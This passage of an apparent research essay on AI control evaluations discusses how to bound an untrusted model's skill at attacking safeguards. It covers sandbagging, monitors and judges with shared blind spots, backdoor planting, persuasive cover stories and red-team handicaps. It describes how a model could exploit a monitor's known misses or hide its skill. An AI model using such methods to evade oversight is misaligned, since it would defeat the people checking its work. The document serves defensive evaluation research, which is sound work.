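Engels and colleagues also estimated that oversight in Backdoor Code would succeed 10.0% of the time across a gap of 400 points in general ability. This figure allows for intermediate steps, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result, so direct oversight would do no better.

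The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The 10% figure is itself an extrapolation that assumes the fitted lines stay straight.

Small measurement errors grow quickly when evaluators extrapolate beyond their data. Suppose two trusted models have general ratings of 1100 and 1300, and evaluators measure each model's attack rating with a standard error of 30 points. If they draw a line through the two results to predict the attack rating of an untrusted model with a general rating of 1700, the prediction has a standard error of 30 × √(3² + 2²), or about 108 points. If the predicted rating is 400 points above the overseer's, the overseer's estimated chance of winning is 9%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 25% from measurement error in the two attack ratings alone.

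The method fails when a skill lies off the fitted line. Suppose the line puts the untrusted model 200 points ahead of the overseer, but intensive training on security work has made it 300 points better at this attack than the line predicts. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 24% to about 5%, and no amount of data from the trusted models would have shown the difference. The trusted models would be even less informative if they were all below *g*₁, because they would all fail and the evaluators would see a flat line with no sign of where it starts to rise.

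### What happened on the Zero Energy range

Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never completing a test attack to completing it every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the tests, which took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI gave it strong security and, unlike its earlier ranges, no deliberate way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

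GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's other run.

A developer who had used GPT-5.6 Sol as a stand-in for GPT-6 Astra would have measured a success rate of zero. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which puts its true success rate above 76% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong attacker by most standards, and in July it had produced working exploits for 166 flaws in the Linux kernel. But its skill at individual steps did not show how close it or its successors were to completing a whole attack.

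AISI's own forecast was wrong too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had extensive data on such models and had already revised its estimates of how fast they were improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

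One important limitation of the test was a misconfiguration that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they began as if someone had already partly broken into the network. AISI plans to correct this and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. Some Windows security features were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports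 a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, which is closer to what a control evaluation tests.

These caveats affect conclusions about real networks more than the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same setup error and still failed. The error may have brought the task just within the newer models' reach, and all three models might have scored zero on the network AISI meant to build, despite having very different abilities.

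The two newer models also had identical scores, because both succeeded every time, but they differed in speed and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Partial progress can also distinguish between models that fail. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an easier range in only three of ten attempts, but completed 22 steps on average. Evaluators who extrapolate should therefore record how far each attack got, how long it took and what it cost.

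Tests with intermediate scores better show how unevenly attack skills can improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on two sets of tasks. In FrontierCyber, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and in CyScenarioBench, they try to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The last column of the table shows how many Elo points the newer model would have had to gain to account for the difference in scores, if each test were an opponent with a fixed rating.

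| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | About 410 points |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | About 150 points |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | About 200 points |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | About 240 points |

The conversion is rough, since these percentages come from limited sets of tasks that differ in many ways. Even so, the same change of model produced gains that differed by a factor of more than 2.5. An evaluator who applied the gain from the medium tasks to the easy ones would have predicted a success rate of about 28% instead of 63%.

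### Using a trusted model as the judge

A trusted model can be used as the monitor, to catch attacks as they happen, or as the scorer, to judge afterwards which attacks succeeded. Using the same model for both can make a control evaluation almost worthless.

Suppose a stand-in carries out 100 attacks and the monitor catches 70, so the true success rate is 30%. The scorer also recognises 70% of attacks. If its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it will recognise about 21 of the 30 attacks that got through, and the evaluators will measure a success rate of about 21%. If they know that the scorer misses three attacks in ten, they can divide by 0.7 to correct this to 30%. If the scorer is a copy of the monitor with exactly the same blind spots, it will recognise none of the 30, and the measured rate will be zero even after this correction.

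Using another company's model reduces this problem but may not remove it. In the finance test described earlier, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared far more errors than chance would produce. Similar training data could give models from different companies the same blind spots about code.

Asking one model for repeated verdicts helps only if its mistakes are random. Engels and colleagues had each overseer in Backdoor Code judge a program five times and took the majority verdict. If a judge has a 70% chance of catching any given flaw on each try, the majority of five independent verdicts will catch it about 84% of the time. But if the judge always catches the same 70% of flaws and misses the rest, five verdicts are no better than one, and an attacker that knows which flaws the judge misses will succeed every time.

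There is some evidence that more capable judges do better even when attackers improve too. In Engels and colleagues' debate game, judges became more accurate on most sets of questions as their general ability rose, while debaters did not become better at misleading them. But each set had only 20 questions. Across a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

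The judges in that game also could not see the source texts behind the questions. In a control evaluation, the judge should have the extra information. The evaluators can give the judge the original and altered programs, tests the attacker has never seen, and the record of a cooperative stand-in's attacks. With that record, even a much weaker model can confirm that a flaw is real. The attackers in Backdoor Code had to name the triggering input, so nobody had to rely on a model's opinion about whether the backdoor worked.

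More information doesn't always help a judge. Taylor and colleagues' investigators could examine the models' internal activity and had an honest, weaker model for comparison, but they still flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. They had no reliable way to interpret this evidence. They identified a sandbagger they had missed only when they could train the models and saw its scores rise sharply after a single demonstration. A judge therefore benefits most from information that settles the question directly, such as an experiment whose result would be different if the work were sound.

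Evaluators also need to know how often their judge is wrong about attacks like the untrusted model's. If the attacker is superhuman, they can't measure this with flaws planted by human experts. They would need examples as skilled as the attacker's for which they already know the right answer, and those have to come from a stand-in model that can produce them and will disclose them.

### When these models can support a bound

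Developers should ask the untrusted model to attack even if they suspect it of sandbagging, because any success is still evidence that an attack can work. They need much more supporting evidence before they can use its failures to help establish an upper bound.

Evaluators could test their elicitation method by hiding a similar skill behind a password in a copy of the untrusted model, then asking colleagues who don't know the password to recover it. If the colleagues reached only half the success rate the model has with the password, the evaluators would know that their method was inadequate. Full recovery would be encouraging but not conclusive, because Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

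Extrapolation from trusted attackers is most reliable when several of them succeed only some of the time, and the untrusted model is only slightly more capable than the best of them. The evaluators also need some evidence that the untrusted model is close to the fitted line. They could look at how well it does related work where it has less reason to hold back, such as finding flaws for the company's own engineers. If it does much better there than its general ability predicts, they should assume its attacks are better than predicted too.

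Evaluators can use all of these stand-ins together and base the bound on the most successful one, since adding another can't make the red team's best attack worse. But all of them could fail to reveal a skill that first appears in the newest model, because people can't demonstrate it, older trusted models don't have it, and the newest model may hide it.

A trusted model is a much more promising stand-in if it already has the skill at a superhuman level and is only slightly behind the untrusted model. It can then try its hardest to attack, honestly record what it did for the judge, and supply demonstrations that no human can. Fine-tuning the untrusted model on those demonstrations may bring out attacks better than the trusted model's own. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models similarly outperformed the weaker model they had learned from.

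## Bounds that do not depend on matching the attacker's skill

If evaluators have no human or AI stand-in with the skill they need to bound, they can still give a weaker red team advantages that the real system would lack, or rely on safeguards that limit what any attacker can achieve. Both approaches replace the assumption that the red team is as skilled as the system with a different assumption.

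### How many attempts make up for less skill

More attempts are the simplest advantage to give. Suppose the system would succeed with probability *a* in the single attack it makes, and each independent red-team campaign succeeds with probability *r*. At least one of *k* campaigns then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. This is as high as *a* if

*k* ≥ ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *r*)

The table uses the Elo formula to put rough numbers on this. It assumes that the system is evenly matched with the safeguards, so that *a* is 50%, and that the red team is weaker than the system by a known number of rating points.

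| Red team's deficit in points | Chance of success per campaign | Campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 3 |
| 400 | 9% | 8 |
| 800 | 1% | 70 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 694 |

Each additional 400 points multiplies the number of campaigns by about ten. A company could run eight campaigns, and perhaps 70 if they were short, but could hardly run 694.

If all the campaigns fail, the result bounds any system whose lead is no larger than the evaluators allowed for. The evaluators have to know roughly how large the lead is, and the campaigns have to be independent, which they won't be if every team learned from the same textbooks. The red team also needs some chance of success. If *r* is zero, as it may have been for academic cryptographers who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis, no number of attempts is enough.

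Evaluators can also give the red team months instead of hours, or the source code of the safeguards. These advantages are harder to quantify, because nobody knows how many rating points a month or a set of design documents is worth. Chess players can convert advantages in their game into rating points.

### Chess at odds

In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event where 17 people played the engine, which started without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws, while the engine moved at blitz speed on a home computer. The engine won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five. The humans' average rating was 2166, and the engine's results were those of a player rated 2321.

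The project estimates from these and other games that a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine if given an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 if given an extra knight. The best engines are rated around 3700 without a handicap, so starting without a rook lowers an engine's rating by something like 1,300 points, and starting without a knight by 1,100. These figures are rough, since engines and humans are rated in separate pools and this engine was moving quickly.

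Thinking time can also be converted into rating points. Against top grandmasters in blitz, the engine without its rook performed at 2909, about 600 points better than in the slow games. In a 60-move game, the slow format gives a human about 24 times as long to think, so each doubling of the time was worth roughly 130 points. At that rate, the best human would need about 100 times the usual thinking time to close the gap of nearly 900 points with the best engines playing without a handicap. The real figure is probably higher, because each further doubling is likely to help less.

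Other matches had similar results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports 14 games in which a grandmaster named Liang had an extra knight against Leela. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four games, Liang won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin, also a grandmaster, then played eight slow games with the same advantage and led 4–3 before the last one, according to a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

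Even experts can misjudge the value of a handicap they haven't tried. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had expected the step up from a knight to a rook to make more difference. The traditional piece values would have misled him, since they make a rook worth five pawns and a knight three, whereas the Jerusalem report puts the rook at only about four pawns when the engine gives it up at the start.

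The handicap needed to even a game also grows as engines improve. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network trained specifically to play without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to two, with two draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that by March 2026 an engine was giving up its queen for a knight in blitz. Strong players tried more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. He scored 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. A handicap that would have been far too large a few years earlier was about right for one of the strongest blitz players in the world.

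### Why software and persuasion have no such prices

Chess has an exchange rate because a missing rook is the same handicap in every game and nobody disputes the result. There is also plenty of data, since the odds-playing engines had completed over a million games by December 2025.

A month of extra time has no such fixed meaning in software security. It may nearly guarantee success against a program with many ordinary flaws, but it doesn't help if finding the only flaw requires an unknown method. The red team can't tell beforehand which kind of program it has. It also can't repeat the test on the same program, because a team that has broken in once knows how to do it again.

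In one test of restrictions on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when held to roughly the same length and speed. But the listeners were judging British policy proposals, and there is no known way to convert their changes of opinion into the share of flawed code changes that a security engineer would approve. A different group of reviewers might also require different restrictions.

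Evaluators could measure how much extra time and information a human red team needs to make up for a gap in skill. They could give the humans three months and full documentation, give a trusted model neither, and compare their results on attacks that witnesses can confirm. If the humans did as well as the model, the same advantages would be enough to match a system of about that model's skill on that kind of software, but they might be far too small for the next model.

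### Granting the result of a skill

Evaluators can give the red team a secret flaw instead of helping it find one. They build a backdoor into the test copy of a machine and tell only the red team how to use it. The team that runs the safeguards doesn't know which machine has the backdoor. The exercise then measures how far an attacker gets after using the backdoor, so nobody needs the skill to find one.

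This means evaluators don't have to decide how large a handicap should be, because the red team receives everything the skill could have produced. Evaluators could treat the other two skills the same way. For planted flaws, the red team could choose a few code changes that pass review automatically. For cover stories, it could choose one employee who must accept any explanation it offers. If the safeguards still prevent the harm, greater skill at producing those particular results would not have helped the attacker.

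This approach still assumes that the evaluators granted enough flaws. A system might exploit two flaws that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In a network with 12 components, there are 12 ways to choose one component to contain a flaw, 66 ways to choose two and 220 ways to choose three, and these counts don't include differences in what each flaw allows. The evaluators may also have forgotten to list the component that contains the important flaw, such as the machine that records the results.

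The method can also be very pessimistic. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time when the red team has no secret flaw and 40% of the time when it has one. If the system has such a flaw with probability *q*, the overall rate is

5% + 35% × *q*

If *q* were 10%, the bound would be 8.5%. But evaluators cannot reliably measure *q* for a system that might hide what it knows, so the bound they can defend is 40%. Many useful systems would fail a test on those terms, and a company would be tempted to grant less.

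Nuclear regulators settle a similar question by specifying the attacker's abilities in regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a power plant must withstand. These attackers are well trained and willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee or attack the plant's computers. The exact numbers and equipment are secret. At least once every three years, a mock attacking force with those abilities tests each plant's guards. The force only has to match the description, even if some real terrorists are more capable.

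The Commission strengthened the description in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001 had shown what a small group could do, but it openly states that the description still has limits. Plants don't have to defend themselves against an enemy state, and in 2007 the Commission decided against adding attacks by aircraft. The bound therefore covers only the specified attacker, on the assumption that others are responsible for stopping stronger ones.

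A description of a hostile AI system could list what the attacker can achieve instead of what weapons it has. It might say that the attacker knows one undisclosed flaw in any machine on the network, gets nine in ten of its planted flaws past review, and can convince any one employee. That would make the assumptions easy to inspect and dispute. The description would be harder to keep current than one of a terrorist group, because the abilities of AI models change faster.

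### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Safeguards in the second family rule out certain results for every attacker. Memory-safe programming languages are the most widely used example. In C and C++, which were used to write much of the older system software, a mistake can let a program write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, and an attacker can often use this to take control. Rust prevents most such mistakes. Its compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and a running program stops if it tries to go outside the permitted area.

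Google's figures for Android show how large the effect can be. In November 2025, the company said that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. It had found one potential flaw of this kind in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical rate of around 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, but even at the usual 95% upper limit of about 4.7 flaws, the rate for Rust would be nearly one per million lines. That is still about 1,000 times lower, although people have had much longer to look for flaws in the older code.

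The guarantee still depends on the compiler being correct and on programmers being careful in the parts of a Rust program where they switch off some of the checks. A larger limitation is that it doesn't cover other kinds of flaw. A program that doesn't check who may open a file is legal Rust, and so is one that allows the negative holiday entries that most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed. A skilled planter who can't misuse memory would turn to flaws like these.

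Formal verification can rule out more because it uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program satisfies a specification for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use). Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on some 8,700 lines of C. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof found another 144.

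That proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. Later proofs show that the specification enforces access rights, so that one program can't change or read another's data without permission, and that the compiled code matches the C on certain processors. The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe, and that the start-up code, some hand-written machine instructions and the system's configuration are correct. They don't cover what a program can infer from how long operations take.

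DARPA tested the seL4 kernel in a way that resembles granting the attacker a flaw. It gave a team of hackers control of the camera software on an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran seL4, and they couldn't get from there to anything that affected the flight. Their failure is better evidence than most red-team failures because it follows from seL4's proof, so even a more skilled team would have had to break one of the proof's assumptions.

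Attackers do find weaknesses in such assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with formal proofs and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. They found none in the logic the proofs covered.

AI models that can write millions of lines of machine-checked proof should make verification much less work, but someone still has to decide what to prove. If the specification lets the wrong person open a file, a correct proof guarantees that the program will let them open it. An AI that is excellent at planting flaws could plant them in a specification it helps write, and the proof would then make people more confident in the flawed program.

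### Limiting what a system may do

Restricted permissions limit the harm even if the code is full of flaws. Suppose an AI system can make payments of up to $10,000 a day without human approval, and an independent audit finds any improper payment within seven days. Then the system can't steal more than $70,000 before somebody notices, however clever it is. The same reasoning applies to a system that can read only one project's files or has no connection to the internet.

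This bound assumes that the limits work. A limit that only Linux enforces may not restrain a system that can exploit a kernel flaw like those OpenAI found. The same limit built on seL4 would be much stronger, and removing the machine's network hardware is stronger still. Restricting permissions also reduces usefulness more than the other two measures do, because blocking a system from changing important software prevents improvements as well as sabotage.

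The table compares the three measures with the three skills.

| Measure | Planting flaws | Knowing undisclosed flaws | Writing cover stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Prevents most memory flaws but not errors of logic | Leaves far fewer memory flaws to know about | Almost no effect |
| Formal verification | Prevents flaws that violate the specification | Prevents the same flaws, if the assumptions hold | Replaces the author's assurances about whatever the proof covers |
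| Restricted permissions | Limit the harm a flaw can do | Fail if the flaw is in the software that enforces them | Fail if somebody agrees to widen them |

Most of these measures do not stop persuasion, because people decide when the measures apply. An engineer can allow an exception to the language's checks, accept a change to the specification, or give a system access that it says it needs for an urgent repair. The XZ Utils backdoor began this way, when accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and pressed an overstretched maintainer to share control of the project. The maintainer gave Jia Tan access without any failure in the access controls.

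Requiring a second approval helps if the two approvers judge independently. If a cover story convinces each of them 30% of the time, both approve 9% of the time. If the story exploits a belief they share, both may approve nearly 30% of the time. A firmer rule would prevent anyone from widening a system's permissions until a fixed test has confirmed the reason given, and would require the same procedure for changing the rule itself. This limits persuasion by removing discretion, so it will sometimes block an honest request in a real emergency.

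### Bounding every attacker with a hard problem

Cryptographers defend against attackers whose methods they can't foresee by proving a reduction, rather than by trying to imitate every attacker. A reduction shows that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve a certain mathematical problem. If no one can solve that problem with a realistic amount of computing power, no one can break the encryption with that amount either.

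Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 has an unusually simple reduction. The public key is *N*, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. An attacker therefore has to find square roots of such remainders. Suppose somebody has a machine that does this. It can then be used to find the secret primes:

1. Pick a random number *r* and calculate the remainder of *r*² after division by *N*.
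2. Give the machine only that remainder, and let *s* be the square root it returns.
3. Calculate the greatest common divisor of *r* − *s* and *N*.

Since *r*² and *s*² leave the same remainder, *N* divides (*r* − *s*)(*r* + *s*). That remainder normally has four square roots, and the machine has no way to determine which one *r* was. Half the time, *s* is neither *r* nor −*r*, and step 3 then gives one of the primes. For example, if *N* is 77 and *r* is 10, the remainder of 100 is 23. If the machine returns 45, which is also a square root of 23, the greatest common divisor of 45 − 10 = 35 and 77 is 7. Twenty tries would all fail about once in a million times.

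The proof doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it covers a brilliant human, an AI system and a method that nobody has thought of, which a red team can't do. The conversion can weaken the guarantee. If a reduction has to run the attacker 2²⁰ times to solve a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps, it guarantees only that an attack takes about 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

The reduction also covers only the mathematics. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) illustrates this with a keypad on which four digits are visibly worn. If the code uses each of them once, 24 possibilities remain instead of 10,000. Attackers can similarly learn about a secret key from a device's timing, without solving the hard problem.

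Nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, so the bound still depends on how their skill compares with the attacker's. The cryptographer Tal Rabin described such assumptions as in some ways a social belief system, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. She was speaking in 2024, shortly after a researcher had claimed an efficient quantum attack on lattice problems, and experts had needed eight days to find the error in that claim.

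Cryptographers are still in a much better position than control evaluators. Their uncertainty is concentrated in a few public problems that anyone can attack, and failed attacks accumulate over decades. Malware News' *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* counts only three problems behind most of the public-key schemes in use. No one knows how to reduce "getting a flaw past this company's reviewers" to such a problem. Christiano and colleagues' result on backdoors uses the same sort of argument to the attacker's advantage, by showing that some backdoors are as hard to detect as some encryption is to break.

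### When a machine improves on the best attack

A large quantum computer would solve all three of those older problems, so standards bodies have turned to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this pattern. Cryptographers treated structured and generic lattices as about equally hard to break.

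On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time for a fixed number of components grows roughly as

*n*^O(log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each component. Experts had expected exponential growth. If all the hidden constants were 1, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 would raise the cost of the new attack from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while a cost of 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

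The hidden constants are so large that the group estimates the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on even the smallest versions of the two standards, far more than known attacks. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the faster growth in *n* doesn't apply to them directly. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption is different from breaking a standard.

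The standards therefore held. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in them on December 3. The most efficient known attack still takes as much computation as before, but there is less reason to expect it to remain the most efficient. The review group thinks the new attack will probably improve in the near future, and Ryan thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standard keys. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself called the result "a limited signal" that someone could later find weaknesses in structured lattices. In a separate AI result, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. That refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary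 computers.

HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard, lost its entire security margin after surviving two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos had effectively halved its key strength in 60 hours. Key strength is measured in doublings of the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The two years without a successful attack were much weaker evidence of security than they had seemed, because the reviewers were less skilled attackers than the model.

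Failed attacks by strong models can also raise confidence in a system's security. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern, and three of its papers strengthened the case for them. The review group treats this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that only attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography would make people trust it more. This reasoning holds only if the model tried its best, which is harder to assume when the model is attacking its own safeguards.

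The group's advice would also suit control evaluators. The group recommends using the highest security level each application can support, designing systems so that users can quickly replace a broken scheme, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If two schemes each had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing in that time would be 0.25%. The group also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. A control evaluation that reported only "no successful attacks" would leave out most of that information.

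### Stating when an evaluation stops counting

If none of these bounds is available, a developer can still limit the claim. The report of a control evaluation could state that its result applies only to systems no better than the red team at planting flaws, much as the nuclear regulations exclude enemy states. The developer would then have to stop relying on the evaluation once a model exceeded that level, even if no attack had ever succeeded.

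To apply the rule, evaluators have to place the red team and the model on the same scale, which they could do by having both attempt the same attacks and comparing their success rates. If the red team succeeded 50% of the time and the model 60%, the difference would correspond to about 70 rating points. Detecting it with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take nearly 400 attempts by each. At a day per attempt, the red team would need more than a year and a half of working days in total, and several newer models would exist by then.

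Because ratings are measured with error, a model's measured rating needs to be some margin below the limit. If the rating is 100 points below the limit with a standard error of 60 points, the errors follow a bell curve, and nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 5% chance that its true rating is over the limit. A single new release could also use up the whole margin. On Irregular's tests, the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was worth between 150 and 410 points wherever the score changed.

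The scale may stop working at the skill levels where evaluators need it, because people can't grade attacks they can't recognise. Evaluators can partly avoid this by setting the limit lower, for example at the level of a competent professional instead of the best expert. Tests at that level are easier to build and score. But the developer would then have to stop using the evaluation earlier than necessary, perhaps for models that a good red team could still have matched.

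A lower limit does not help against sandbagging, because the evaluation stays in force if a model deliberately scores below the limit. Evaluators could therefore also withdraw the evaluation based on other evidence, such as the model's success at finding flaws for the company's engineers, or an older trusted model's score above the limit. If an older trusted model scores above the limit, evaluators should presume that the newer model is over it too, unless they have strong evidence that it lacks the skill.
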